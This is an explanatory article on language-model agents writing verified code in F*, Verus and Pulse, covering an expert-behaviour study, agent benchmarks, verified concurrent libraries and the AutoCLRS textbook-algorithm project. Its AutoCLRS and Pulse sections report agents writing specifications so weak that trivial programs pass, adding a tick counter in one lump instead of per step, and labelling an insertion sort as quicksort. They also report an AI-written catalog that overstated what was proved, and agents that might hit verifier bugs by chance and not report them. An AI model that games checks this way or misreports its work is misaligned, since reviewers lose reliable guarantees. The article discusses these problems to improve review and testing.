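For *What's in a Proof?* (2025), Jain, Barke and colleagues recorded experts writing and repairing proofs in F* and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. They then built a small F* agent that imitates the way of working they judged most effective.

### The recorded sessions

All eight participants came from Microsoft Research. Four worked in F* and four in Verus. Six maintain or design the language they used, and the other two, one in each language, had intermediate skill. Each participant received two tasks at random, and one F* participant did a third, which makes nine F* sessions and eight Verus sessions.

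One of the four small tasks was binary search, which finds a value in a sorted sequence and is a common tutorial example for both languages. The other three came from MBPP, a collection of short programming exercises. They were to test whether one list occurs as an unbroken run inside another, find the intersection of two arrays without duplicates, and find the difference between the largest and smallest values in a list. Everyone received an English description and some test cases. The Verus participants also received a correct Rust program and only had to specify and prove it, whereas the F* participants had to write the program as well.

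Jain and colleagues wanted to know where experts spend their time, how they use the verifier, and whether some strategies lead to better results than others. They extended the editor plugins for both languages to log every edit, every verifier call and its result, the errors displayed, pauses and lookups. They collected more than 18,000 events. A program then used keywords to label each edit as specification, proof, implementation, structure, comment or test. After each task, participants also rated their effort and described their approach.

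| Task | F*, average minutes | Verus, average minutes | F*, effort out of 10 | Verus, effort out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 45.1 | 11.8 | 7.5 | 2 |
| Sublist | 37.1 | 35.4 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Intersection | 16.7 | 34.4 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Largest difference | 14.2 | 19.0 | 4.5 | 3 |

One F* session and two Verus sessions ended without a finished proof.

The table doesn't show which language is easier, because each average covers only two or three people and the two groups did different work. Jain and colleagues attribute the long F* times for binary search to writing the program. Intersection took twice as long in Verus because it needed much more proof. F* programmers tend to write recursive functions, and the types of the functions they call often supply the facts a proof needs. Verus programs more often loop over arrays, and each loop needs an invariant.

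### Specification, program and proof together

F* participants spent 55–65% of their time on specifications and proofs, 20–40% on the program and 10–20% on tests. They tested with assertions such as `assert (max 0 1 = 1)`, to confirm one case before attempting to prove the general claim. Verus participants spent about 60% of their time on proofs and did not need to test the program they were given.

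Every participant kept working on the specification after starting the program. F* participants usually began with a draft specification and part of the program, did most of the programming in the second quarter of the session, and then returned to the specification. Some were still changing the program in the last quarter. Verus participants spent most of the first quarter on specifications, and about 10% of each later quarter.

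Some of these changes made the proof easier. One Verus participant spent most of a session on a property of subranges of a sequence, then rewrote the invariant as a plain "for all" statement, which Verus accepted immediately. An F* participant wanted to use the standard library's `filter` function but found its specification too weak, so they rewrote the function with a stronger one. Jain and colleagues cite a month-long study of Coq users in which more than 75% of proof attempts required changes to the initial definitions or specifications.

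### How experts read a failure

F* participants called the verifier 3.39 times a minute on average, or roughly 90 times in an average 27-minute session. The paper reports 9.11 calls a minute for Verus, but when it divides the Verus sessions into groups, no group averages more than 5.52, so the size of the difference between the languages is uncertain. Saving a file also calls the solver in both editors, so the counts include routine saves.

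The verifier's answers are often uninformative. F*'s *Interfacing with an SMT solver* has this example:

```
let sqr_is_pos (x:int) : unit = assert (x * x > 0)
```

F* reports that the solver could not prove the query and suggests a more detailed proof or more fuel. Neither would help, because the claim is false for 0. A programmer can find the cause by adding an assumption:

```
let sqr_is_pos (x:int) = assume (x <> 0); assert (x * x > 0)
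```

F* accepts this version, so the only missing fact is that `x` is not 0. The programmer can now see that the type of `x` has to exclude 0. If the missing fact had been true, the next step would have been to prove it and delete the `assume`.

The experts did the same thing in larger proofs. One Verus participant, P8, writes the specification, puts `assume(false)` in the body so that everything passes, and then adds invariants and assertions. When stuck, P8 adds more precise assumptions until the cause is clear. F* participants mostly postponed parts of a proof with `admit` or `assume`, while Verus participants more often commented out code.

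Postponing parts of the proof also keeps the number of displayed errors low. It averaged 1.49 in F* and 1.9 in Verus, but rose to between 35 and 40 in some Verus sessions. P8 never had more than four errors and finished both tasks. Two other participants failed at the same tasks and called the verifier at least twice as often. Jain and colleagues take this as a reason to call the verifier in a measured way, but those participants may have called it more often because they were stuck.

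### Three strategies

To look for strategies, the group applied k-means clustering, a method that sorts items with similar measurements into a chosen number of groups. The measurements included the share of early edits that concerned the specification, the rate of verifier calls and the share of time without errors. These are the results for F*:

| Group | Sessions | Specification edits in first quarter | Verifier calls per minute | Finished | Median minutes |
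|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification-first planners | 2 | 74% | 3.63 | 100% | 21.9 |
| Balanced | 4 | 50% | 1.78 | 100% | 22.7 |
| Rapid verifiers | 3 | 46% | 6.54 | 67% | 24.4 |

Jain and colleagues conclude that planning the specification first leads to faster and more successful work, but the evidence is weak. The groups differ in success by one unfinished session and in median time by two and a half minutes, while the average time per task ranges from 14 to 45 minutes. In Verus, the planner group has a single member. For F*, proof-related edits are all labelled as specification, so the 74% may include a good deal of early proof writing.

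Two F* participants finished the intersection task, one with 30 lines in about 14 minutes and the other with 97 lines in about 19. The shorter solution used an existing function to remove duplicates, while the longer one included several new lemmas about sorted lists. One F* participant failed despite sensibly splitting the task into removing duplicates and finding the intersection.

### The two-agent prototype

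The group's prototype divides the work between two language-model agents. The "proof expert" plans the proof using o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. As instructed, it works out a specification first, then chooses how to represent the data, divides the problem into helper functions and lists the lemmas likely to be needed. It produces a proof sketch, which need not be valid F*.

The "syntax expert" uses the language manual to turn this sketch into F* code, which F* then checks. If F* reports an error, such as the type mismatch in the paper's example, the agents use the message to correct the code or revise the sketch. This repeats until F* accepts the program.

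The prototype looks up documentation and examples with GraphRAG, a retrieval method that Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024) introduced in *From Local to Global*. Ordinary embedding-based retrieval finds individual passages that resemble a query. GraphRAG first has a language model extract the things each passage mentions and the relationships between them. For a programming manual, these might be a list function, a lemma about it and the link between the two. A program combines the results into a graph and divides it into nested clusters of closely connected items. The language model then summarizes each cluster.

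To answer a question, the model drafts partial answers from different batches of summaries and scores each from 0 to 100 for helpfulness. It drops those that score 0 and combines the best of the others into a final answer.

Edge and colleagues designed and tested GraphRAG for broad questions about a whole collection, such as its main themes. They note that ordinary retrieval works well when a few passages contain the answer. A broad answer may help a planner decide how to represent a sorted sequence, but an agent that needs the exact name of a lemma has a narrow question. Jain and colleagues did not run their prototype without GraphRAG, so its contribution is unknown.

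### Eight calls, seven calls and a limit of thirty

The group tried the prototype on the tasks that its F* participants had found easiest and hardest. The prototype solved the largest-difference task with 8 verifier calls and binary search with 7. The group also gave the same task prompts to o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, which could correct its own attempts but had no tools for looking things up. o4-mini had solved neither task after 30 calls.

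The paper describes this as a potential 3.75-fold reduction in verifier calls, which is 30 divided by 8. But the group stopped the comparison model after 30 failed calls, so nobody knows how many it would have needed. The factor depends on that cutoff. It would have been 2 with a cutoff of 16 calls, and 10 with a cutoff of 80 if the model had still failed.

The comparison also changes several things at once. The prototype had a stronger model, access to documentation and a division into two roles, and any of these could explain its success. Binary search appears in F* tutorials, so the documentation search may have found a worked solution, which might be why the task that was hardest for people took the prototype no more calls than the easiest one. The experiment shows that such an agent can work, but two tasks with few repeated runs are not enough to estimate the success rate or saving to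 expect elsewhere.

### Whether agents need the experts' plan

A much larger test in Verus suggests that the value of an imposed plan depends on the model. In *VeruSAGE-Bench*, Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) collected 849 proof tasks from eight verified systems. They ran several models in a general coding agent, which chooses its own steps, and in a structured system where a planner assigns steps to more than 16 specialised agents. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

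| Model | General coding agent | Planner with specialised agents |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17 | 41 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 67 |

The planner more than doubled the score of o4-mini, the model that had failed in the F* comparison, but Sonnet 4.5 did better without it. The budget may explain part of that difference, because the structured system stopped after 20 steps or 20 minutes and cost about \$1.50 per task with Sonnet 4.5, compared with \$5.60 for the coding agent. Claude Opus 4.5, which Yang and colleagues ran only in the coding agent, solved 94%.

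Simple retrying can also succeed with a capable model. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a Coq agent that receives the failing step after each attempt and can retry up to 30 times, with no prescribed way to divide up the proof. The agent proved every lemma in the test, so o4-mini's failure after 30 calls is weak evidence against unstructured retrying in general.

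Planning still matters where a proof needs a new idea. Sonnet 4.5 often failed at tasks that required an inductive invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For example, to prove that a counter that starts at 0 and increases by 2 at each step never equals 5, it is not enough to use the property "not 5", because a step from 3 would lead to 5. The proof has to establish the stronger property that the counter is always even. *Proofs Promptly* (Ioannidis, Swamy and Ebner, 2026) describes a division of labour for F* agents in which the human expert can supply such a key invariant.

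### What single-shot tests leave out

Chakraborty and colleagues gave their models ten attempts but no error messages, whereas the F* experts called the verifier about 90 times in an average session. The experts could also test the program on examples, postpone difficult parts, add lemmas and change the specification. Fine-tuned StarCoder's 43.98% measures how often a model could write a complete definition without any of this help. That result is useful for judging a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, but it is little evidence of what a model could do if it worked as the experts did.

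In the Verus test, Sonnet 4.5's first attempt was correct on only 3% of tasks, but it eventually solved 81%. The 3% probably understates its single-shot ability, since a model that can run the verifier doesn't need to get its first draft right. Opus 4.5 ran Verus more than 16 times per task when it had to find its own helper lemmas.

A test that allowed all of the experts' methods would let an agent weaken the specification until the proof passes, and the verifier would not detect the change. Yang and colleagues let their models revise proofs freely but used a separate checker to ensure that the task stayed the same. This keeps most of the iteration but rules out changing the specification, which the experts often found they needed to do partway through a proof.

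## Coding agents writing concurrent libraries in Pulse

In early 2026, Nikhil Swamy, a researcher who works on F* and Pulse at Microsoft, let a language model work much as the experts in the study had, free to run the checker, add lemmas and change its own program. With his guidance, the coding agent wrote about 10,000 lines of verified code and proofs, including, by his count, six sequential libraries and two concurrent ones. He described the results on 4 February in a post on the website of his research group, RiSE.

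In late spring 2025, he and his colleague Matthai Philipose had wondered whether AI could help them build provably correct versions of textbook algorithms. They set the idea aside because the models they had were too weak, even after reinforcement learning on F* and Pulse code.

The February agent was Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose Anthropic model with no F*-specific training. The newer agent had a much stronger model, so this does not show that the earlier training was useless. Nobody has reported how the same training would affect a model like Opus 4.5.

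### The agent's loop

*Getting Started*, the practical introduction to agents in the F* manual, describes how such an agent works. The agent first writes a plan in ordinary language, then calls tools to read and write files and run F*. If F* reports an error, the agent reads the message, changes the code and runs F* again. After several rounds it declares the task complete.

The manual's example is a request for a function that reverses a list, with a proof that reversing a list twice gives back the original. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a 43-line file. Its function `rev` goes through the list and moves each element to the front of a second list, which is fast but makes the proof less direct. The agent therefore added two lemmas, in which `@` joins two lists:

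rev (first :: rest) = rev rest @ [first]
rev (xs @ ys) = rev ys @ rev xs

(The first is a special case of the lemma in the file.) The main proof is then by induction:

rev (rev (first :: rest))
= rev (rev rest @ [first]), by the first lemma
= rev [first] @ rev (rev rest), by the second lemma
= [first] @ rest, by the recursive call
= first :: rest

The request mentioned neither lemma, so the agent had to divide the proof into lemmas itself, unlike the models in the benchmark by Chakraborty and colleagues. However, list reversal is a common exercise, so Sonnet 4.6 had probably seen a similar proof in training.

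Agents also do their own retrieval. In the textbook project that followed the February experiment, Swamy saw them search the F* libraries with `grep`, which lists every line containing a given piece of text, and `sed`, which can print selected lines of a file. This is cruder than comparing embeddings, but the agent can search again after each error, when it has more information about what the proof lacks.

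Being able to search code should help agents with the most common error of the 2024 models, which was using names that F* could not find. For example, StarCoder referred to `lemma_eq_intro` in the wrong module and had no way to detect the mistake. An agent could search for the name and find the right module within seconds.

### An outdated loop and one good example

The agent's first failure in the February experiment came from an outdated way of writing loops. Pulse is a young language whose syntax has changed, and F*'s *Loops & Recursion* still contains traces of the older syntax. Its general description of a loop writes the invariant as `invariant (b:bool). p`, where `b` is the result of the loop's test. One formula then has to describe the memory before the test runs, when it succeeds and when it fails. The programs in the same chapter do not use `b`. An agent that reads the chapter finds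 both forms, and this one may well have tried the older one.

Swamy solved the problem by putting one example of a current loop into the prompt. Even a very short program can show the syntax. The manual's chapter has one that multiplies `x` by `y` through repeated addition, and its loop looks like this, slightly shortened:

```
while (!ctr < x)
invariant exists* (c a:nat).
  pts_to ctr c ** pts_to acc a **
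  pure (c <= x /\ a == c * y)
{ acc := !acc + y; ctr := !ctr + 1 }
```

The cell `ctr` counts the additions and `acc` holds the running total. The exclamation mark reads a cell, `exists*` means that some values `c` and `a` exist, and `pure` marks a statement about values rather than memory. Before the loop, both cells contain 0, so the invariant is true. Each pass increases `c` by 1 and `a` by `y`, which keeps `a` equal to `c * y`. When the loop ends, `c` is no longer less than `x`. By the invariant, `c` is also not greater than `x`, so `c` equals `x` and the total is `x * y`.

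The F* manual calls such an example a template. F*'s *Rubrics, Templates, and Audits* notes that automated retrieval can also supply templates, but it concentrates on those that a person prepares with an agent's help. In the 2024 experiments, a program chose the related examples by comparing types, before the model had written anything. Swamy chose his after seeing what went wrong, and he knew which style was current. A similarity search has no information about which style is current, so it would rate an old loop and a new loop over the same array as almost identical. If most of the code it searches is old, it will mostly find old loops.

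One example could have such a large effect because the agent already knew how to reason about loops and lacked only a piece of syntax. Chakraborty and colleagues tested related examples with Phi-2, which had to write the whole definition without any feedback, so we can't determine whether a person chooses better examples than a search program by comparing Phi-2 with Swamy's agent. Someone would have to give the same agent both kinds of example on the same tasks.

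### From bubble sort to a hashtable

These are four of the sequential tasks, with their approximate sizes:

| Task | Lines of code and proof |
|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 200 |
| Ring buffer | 500 |
| Priority queue | 1,500 |
| Hashtable | 4,000 |

Bubble sort took the agent about ten minutes. The algorithm goes through an array repeatedly and swaps neighbouring elements that are out of order. Every change is a swap, so it is easy to prove that the result is a permutation of the input. The loop invariants mainly have to describe which part of the array is already sorted.

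A ring buffer is a queue stored in an array of fixed size. When the queue reaches the end of the array, it continues at the beginning. If the array has n places and the queue starts at place s, then element i is at place (s + i) mod n. For example, in an array of four places, a queue of two elements that starts at place 3 occupies places 3 and 0. Users of the library think of the queue as a list, so the proof has to show that adding or removing an element changes the list correctly even when the positions wrap around.

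A priority queue returns the most urgent element first. The usual implementation is a heap, an array in which the element at place i comes no later in the order than those at places 2i + 1 and 2i + 2. To remove the first element, a program moves the last one into its place and then swaps it downwards until the order is right. Until then, the heap is out of order at one place. The loop invariant must describe this exception exactly, so it is harder to write than one for a structure that is always in order.

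A hashtable stores values under keys and computes where to look for each value from its key. Two keys can lead to the same place, so the table needs a rule for where to put the second one. Because changing one entry can affect searches for others, the proof must show that after every operation, a search still finds any key that is in the table.

The line counts are only a rough guide to difficulty, because an agent may write a longer proof than it needs and a hashtable has more operations than a sorting function. But they show that the agent could keep thousands of lines of dependent code and proof consistent. By comparison, an average problem in the first F* benchmark required about ten lines.

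Pulse did not yet check that loops terminate when the agent wrote these libraries. It guaranteed only partial correctness, which means that if a program finishes, its result meets the specification. F* demonstrates the gap with a function that should count a number down to 0 but adds 1 at each step instead. Pulse accepts it. The function never returns, so it never returns a wrong result. A person who reviewed the February code therefore had to check the loops for termination by hand. (Swamy's colleague Gabriel Ebner added a termination check for loops during the textbook project.)

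### The reader-writer lock

Threads that use the same data at the same time can interfere with each other, and a lock prevents this. An ordinary lock admits one thread at a time. A reader-writer lock admits either any number of threads that only read the data or a single thread that changes it. The reader-writer lock is faster if most threads only read, but it is harder to prove correct, and the agent needed more help with it than with any other task.

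Pulse distinguishes reading from writing through fractional permissions, an idea credited to John Boyland. Every `pts_to` assertion includes a permission for a memory cell, which is a number greater than 0 and at most 1. A thread needs permission 1 to write to the cell, but any permission lets it read. A thread can give half of its permission to another thread, and the two can later recombine their permissions. The permissions for a cell never add up to more than 1, so while one thread has permission 1, no other thread can read or change the cell.

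F*'s *Spin Locks* builds an ordinary lock from a single number in memory, which is 0 when the lock is free and 1 when a thread has it. The lock also needs an invariant, which in concurrent code is a statement that must be true at all times so that every thread can rely on it. F*'s *Atomic Operations and Invariants* explains that a thread may use whatever the invariant owns, but only for one atomic step, which no other thread can interrupt. The invariant must be true again by the end of that step.

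The invariant of the ordinary lock fits on one line:

```
exists* v. pts_to r v ** maybe (v = 0ul) p
```

Here `r` is the cell with the number, `0ul` is 0 written as a machine integer, and `p` is permission to use the protected data. The invariant owns the cell, and if the number is 0, it also owns `p`. To take the lock, a thread uses an atomic operation called compare-and-swap, which changes the number to 1 only if it is 0. If this succeeds, the number was 0, so the invariant owned `p` and the thread can take it. The invariant is still true afterwards because it does not require `p` when the number is 1. If the operation fails, the thread tries again.

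A reader-writer lock has to lend out part of `p` and get it back. Suppose that the lock gives each new reader half of the permission it has left, and that two readers, A and B, come and go:

| Event | Lock has | A has | B has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is reading | 1 | | |
| A enters | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| B enters | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| A leaves | 3/4 | | 1/4 |
| B leaves | 1 | | |

When no readers remain, the lock has the full permission again and could admit a writer. But suppose the invariant records only the number of readers and that the lock has some fraction of the permission. Pulse can then prove that there are no readers, but not that the fraction is 1, so it rejects the code that admits a writer. The invariant must also record that the lock's permission and the readers' permissions always add up to 1.

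One solution is to lend every reader the same fraction, 1/N, for some large number N. With k readers, the lock has

1 − k/N

which is 1 when k is 0. The lock must turn away the Nth reader, because a permission in Pulse has to be greater than 0.

When a reader releases the lock, the code subtracts 1 from k, so the proof must still show that k is not 0 and that no writer has the lock. Ghost state, which is used only in the proof, can help show this. Susan Owicki and David Gries had the idea of giving each thread a ghost record of its contribution to a shared result, and F*'s *Parallel Increment* uses it to prove that two threads' increments to a shared counter add up correctly. For the reader-writer lock, let g be a ghost cell. Each reader gets 1/N of the permission for g. The lock has the remaining 1 − k/N while there are k readers and all of it while there is a writer.

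Now suppose that a reader tries to leave while a writer has the lock. The lock would have permission 1 for g and the reader would have 1/N, which adds up to more than 1. This is impossible, so Pulse can discard the case. The same argument shows that k is not 0. A reader also can't leave twice, since it gives up its share of g the first time. (In the manual's simple lock, a thread can release the lock twice by mistake. With a count of readers, the same mistake could admit a writer while somebody is still reading.)

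Swamy tried three times to explain to the agent in English what to do, without success. He then wrote the invariant himself in about 30 lines, and the agent produced a verified module of about 1,200 lines from it. His invariant may differ in form from the one given here, but it has to solve the same problems.

The agents probably fail because an English explanation leaves out the hard part. "Each reader gets a fraction of the permission" is correct, but it doesn't specify how large the fractions are, where the proof records their sum, or how a reader proves that it is still counted. The error messages don't help much either. If the invariant omits the sum, the reader code still passes the check, and the error appears only in the writer code, as a missing permission. An agent may then spend a long time trying to repair the writer code when the mistake is in the invariant. Claude Sonnet 4.5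 had shown a similar weakness in Verus, where it often failed at proofs that needed a new inductive invariant.

The agent wrote the second concurrent library, a counting semaphore, by adapting the finished reader-writer lock. A semaphore limits how many threads can use something at once. To allow at most ten open connections, for example, it starts with ten permits. Each thread takes one and later returns it, and a thread that finds none has to wait. The permits in the semaphore and those held by threads always add up to ten, so the proof needs the same kind of bookkeeping as the lock, and the agent could reuse the idea the expert had found there.

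The later textbook project leaves open whether agents can now find such invariants alone. Swamy wrote none of its code, specifications or proofs, but the agent left out the textbook's chapter on multi-threaded algorithms.

### One expert and eight libraries

The experiment shows that a general-purpose agent can write substantial verified programs in Pulse. It is much weaker evidence of how often an agent would succeed, because Swamy chose the tasks and reported on libraries that the agent finished. He gave no success rate, so we can't predict how the agent would do on another data structure.

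He is also one of the people best qualified to help the agent, having worked on the logic underneath Pulse with Ebner, Martínez and colleagues (2025). Few other users could have seen why the lock's proof was stuck and written the missing 30 lines. A beginner with the same agent might have completed the bubble sort but not the lock.

The tasks were also well known. Models' training data includes many sorting functions and hashtables in ordinary languages, and verified versions are public. Verus' *RwLock*, for example, documents a verified reader-writer lock in that language's library, built from atomic operations and a count of readers. The agent therefore did not have to invent the data structures, though it still had to write a proof that Pulse would accept.

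The experiment also had no control, such as the same tasks given to an older model in the same agent or to Opus 4.5 without tools, so it cannot separate the model's contribution from the loop's. We don't know whether a fourth explanation in English, or a fresh start, would have been enough for the lock.

A later report by Ioannidis, Swamy and three colleagues, presented at a programming languages conference in August 2026, covers more kinds of work. They call their account "anecdotal". Besides writing data structures for a standard library, their agents translated unverified code into a formal language and moved existing proofs to new frameworks. Three experts completed the case studies in two weeks, and Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that the proofs would have taken roughly half a year by hand. If they mean half a year of one person's work, the agents reduced about 26 person-weeks to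 6, a factor of a little more than 4. But nobody did the work by hand, so the factor depends on the experts' own guess.

### Cost and trust in the verifier

In the February post, Swamy also raised two problems, the cost of running agents at scale and the question of how far we can trust the verifier. A month later, Swamy wrote that both remained.

The list-reversal example cost about \$0.33, less than a cent per line. At that rate, 10,000 lines would cost about \$77, but real projects will cost more because a hard proof can take many failed attempts before yielding usable lines. The F* developers warn that most people will need a paid plan for anything more serious than this example, and that proof-oriented programming could become limited to people with access to the most expensive models.

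Trust in the verifier matters more when an agent writes the proofs. F*, Pulse and Z3 are large programs, and a bug in any of them could let a false proof pass. A person who came across such a bug would probably notice that the proof made no sense. An agent tries many variants and stops when one passes, so it is more likely to find the bug by accident and less likely to report it. It is easier to stop an agent from skipping a proof with `assume` or `admit`. The F* project recommends running the checker with `--report_assumes error`, which makes it reject any file that uses either one.

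A concurrent library also depends on assumptions about the hardware. Pulse treats reading or writing a 32-bit number as an atomic step, and F* warns that this may be false on some machines. A lock that relies on this assumption could fail on those machines, even if its proof is correct and the verifier has no bugs.

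## AutoCLRS: fifty textbook algorithms and the problem of weak specifications

In March 2026, Swamy reported on a project ten times as large as the concurrent libraries he had described in February. Agents had written more than 100,000 lines of F* and Pulse, covering 52 algorithms and data structures from *Introduction to Algorithms*, a standard textbook often called CLRS after its authors' initials. He had written one key invariant by hand for the earlier project, but this time he wrote no specification, code or proof and gave the agents only instructions in English.

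The agent, Copilot CLI running Claude Opus 4.6, had the text of the book. In a one-line prompt, Swamy first asked it to pick algorithms and data structures and implement them with proofs of correctness. It chose about 50 from 22 chapters and quickly produced around 10,000 lines. Swamy then had to work out what those lines proved. He spent about a month, between other work, criticising the specifications and having the agents revise them. The result, AutoCLRS, is public.

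Many of these algorithms already had machine-checked proofs. *Verified Textbook Algorithms*, by Nipkow, Eberl and Haslbeck, surveys earlier proofs, mostly of algorithms from the same textbook, including proofs about running time. The agents may have learned from such work, so the project is better evidence of how much they can produce than of whether they can find new proofs.

By Swamy's rough count, 5,000 of the lines are specification. A reviewer can in principle skip the other 95,000, because F* has checked the proofs. But that still leaves nearly 100 lines per algorithm, and a reviewer has to understand each algorithm to judge its specification. Even Swamy's catalog of what the project proves came from an AI review, and he advised readers to treat it with caution.

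### Four specifications for Dijkstra's algorithm

Swamy's main example is Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest distance from a source vertex in a graph to every other vertex. Suppose a graph has three vertices, with an edge of length 1 from vertex 0 to vertex 1, an edge of length 2 from 1 to 2, and an edge of length 5 from 0 to 2. If vertex 0 is the source, the correct distances are 0, 1 and 3.

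The algorithm starts with distance 0 for the source and a very large placeholder for the other vertices. It repeatedly takes the nearest unvisited vertex and checks whether going through it shortens the route to any other. Here it visits vertex 0 first and records a distance of 1 to vertex 1 and 5 to vertex 2. It then visits vertex 1 and replaces the 5 with 3, because the route to vertex 2 through vertex 1 has length 1 + 2 = 3.

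The agent's first specification required almost nothing. Besides fixing the array's length, it stated only that the source's distance to itself was at most 0:

```
Seq.index sdist' source <= 0
```

`sdist'` is the final contents of the distance array. The program sets the source's entry to 0 at the start and never raises it, so F* could verify this without reasoning about shortest paths. A program that only set this entry would also have passed.

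When Swamy asked for more, one of the intermediate versions came back with an extra loop and an extra output, `tri_result`. The loop checked the triangle inequality, which requires that no edge offer a shorter route than the recorded distances. The postcondition then contained this clause, slightly shortened:

```
vtri == true ==> triangle_inequality sweights sdist' n
```

The clause requires the inequality to hold if the final value of `tri_result` is true. This is easy to verify because the loop has tested the inequality, so there is no need to prove that Dijkstra's algorithm guarantees it. A program that always set `tri_result` to false would satisfy the clause with any distances.

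The loop is also unnecessary, since the distances from a correct run always pass the test. Swamy suspects that the agent was imitating Bellman-Ford, another shortest-path algorithm in the same chapter, which needs a check at the end because it allows negative edges. Several rounds of reviewing agents missed the mistake, and Swamy found it himself.

A later version required every distance to be at most the true shortest distance, which rules out routes that are too long. However, an array of zeroes also meets this requirement, because edge lengths cannot be negative. The final version requires equality:

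```
forall (v:nat). v < n ==>
  Seq.index sdist' v == sp_dist sweights n source v
```

For the example graph, the specifications accept the following results:

| Distances to vertices 0, 1 and 2 | First version | Upper bound | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 (correct) | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| 0, 1, 5 (ignores the shorter route) | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| 0, 0, 0 | accepted | accepted | rejected |

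F* correctly accepted all the versions, since each program met its specification. The agent wrote both the programs and the specifications, and a weaker specification is easier to prove.

The final version also depends on `sp_dist`, a recursive function that the agent wrote. The equality alone shows only that two programs agree, and both could be wrong. Two lemmas rule this out by proving that `sp_dist` is the length of a shortest path. The first, `sp_dist_optimal`, states that `sp_dist` is no greater than the length of any path from the source to the vertex. A function that always returned 0 would also satisfy this, so the second, `sp_dist_achievable`, constructs a path whose length is exactly `sp_dist`. A third lemma shows that a vertex is unreachable if `sp_dist` returns the placeholder value for it.

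The program also returns an array of predecessors, from which a user can reconstruct the routes. The specification requires that each reachable vertex v other than the source have a predecessor p such that

distance of v = distance of p + length of the edge from p to v

Swamy thought this looked good apart from some clumsy notation. But the definition he printed allows a vertex to be its own predecessor if the table of edge lengths has a 0 from that vertex to itself, as such tables often do. The equation then only requires the vertex's distance to equal itself plus 0. An array in which every vertex points to itself would pass, though it is useless for finding a route. The agent's code may well fill in useful predecessors, but this specification does not guarantee them.

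The agents made 46 commits (saved sets of changes) to Dijkstra's algorithm and its supporting files, and Swamy commented on its specifications about a dozen times.

### Proofs about running time

Many of the AutoCLRS proofs also put an upper bound on the number of steps a program takes. The agent adds a ghost counter, which exists only in the proof, and increases it by 1 (a "tick") at each counted step. Loop invariants track the total.

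For Dijkstra's algorithm on n vertices, the specification requires exactly n + 2n² ticks. Setting up the distances takes n ticks. Each of the n rounds then takes n ticks to find the nearest unvisited vertex and n to check the edges from it. The three-vertex example therefore takes 3 + 9 + 9 = 21 ticks.

In some early versions, the agent left out the individual ticks and added a large number to the counter at the end. F* accepted this because it treats the counter as an ordinary number and does not track which operations take time. Even for the final version, someone has to read the code to see where the ticks are. Swamy did and found their placement reasonable, though calls to the standard library add no ticks.

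F*'s *On Abstraction & Rubrics* describes a later revision of the sorting algorithms that removes much of this reading. The original insertion sort came with a proof that it uses at most n(n − 1)/2 ticks to sort n numbers. To trust this as a limit on comparisons, a reviewer had to check that every comparison added a tick and that the counter never went down.

The new specification uses a ghost counter that can only increase. It also requires the sorting function to work for elements of any type, so the function cannot compare elements itself and has to call a comparison function that it receives as an argument. The comparison function's type guarantees that each call adds 1 to the counter. An agent can still increase the counter unnecessarily, but this only makes the limit harder to meet.

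One specification of this kind, which the F* developers call a rubric, now covers insertion sort, merge sort, heapsort and quicksort. Previously, each had a slightly different specification, and reviewers had to read each one separately. An agent running GPT-5.5 wrote all four new versions. To confirm their correctness and speed, a reviewer needs to read only the shared specification and the formula for each algorithm's limit.

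The specification counts comparisons but ignores other operations and memory use. It also does not determine which algorithm is used. Insertion sort and quicksort have the same limit on comparisons, n(n − 1)/2, so a type that fits one fits the other, and agents have sometimes written an insertion sort and called it quicksort. *Rubrics as Templates* describes an agent that wrote a verified red-black tree, a kind of balanced search tree, without the textbook version's links from each node to its parent. The developers discovered this by reading the code, and the agent then wrote the textbook version.

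### Termination and the reviewer's work

The final specification of Dijkstra's algorithm would be a weaker guarantee if the program might never finish. Early in the project, Pulse did not check that programs terminate, so reviewers had to read every loop as well as the specifications, which made their work much harder.

The termination check that Gabriel Ebner added lets programmers give a loop a `decreases` clause, as F* already did for recursive functions. If a loop counts i up to n, the programmer can write n − i, and Pulse proves that this gets smaller on every pass. From a few examples the developers wrote by hand, the agent learned to add such clauses to nearly all the loops in AutoCLRS. A reviewer now only needs to check that a loop has the clause, because Pulse proves that the loop terminates. The agent also found a case that the check wrongly rejected and reduced it to a short example,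 which helped the developers fix the bug.

Swamy sees this as a reason to keep developing verification languages even when agents write the proofs, because people do not have to review what the checker can verify. He thinks that agents have mastered the details of proofs like these but still need a lot of guidance on specifications and overall structure, and that reviewing now appears to be the main bottleneck. He also suggests that it might have been better to agree on the specifications first, or to finish one algorithm at a time, than to let the agents write fifty and then criticise the results.

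### Small tests that come with proofs

*Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (Swamy and Lahiri, 2026), a follow-up from April, supports this view. Swamy and Lahiri had agents write a short test for each algorithm in AutoCLRS. Each test runs the algorithm on a small concrete input and must prove that the output is as expected. For insertion sort, the test sorts 3, 1, 2 and proves that the array ends up as 1, 2, 3.

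Such a proof has to rely on the algorithm's specification, so it fails if the specification is too weak, even when the code gives the right answer. A test of the upper-bound version of Dijkstra's algorithm on the three-vertex graph could not have proved that the last distance is 3, because the specification would also allow 0.

The tests revealed significant gaps in 8 of the 52 specifications. One was for inserting an item into a hashtable of fixed size. Insertion may fail when the table is full, so the function returns true or false to report whether it succeeded. The specification described both outcomes correctly but didn't state when failure was allowed, so a function that always returned false and never inserted anything would have satisfied it. The agent's test revealed the gap because the proof had to include a branch for failure even though the table was empty.

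The gap for Prim's algorithm was worse. The algorithm finds a minimum spanning tree, which is a set of edges that connects all the vertices with the smallest total length. For a triangle with edges of length 1, 2 and 3, the answer is the edges of length 1 and 2. The test could not prove this because the specification covered only the sizes of the arrays and a few of their values. Yet the AI-written catalog in Swamy's March post had listed the result as a spanning tree. The agents needed several rounds to strengthen the specification and complete the proof, and the triangle test then succeeded.

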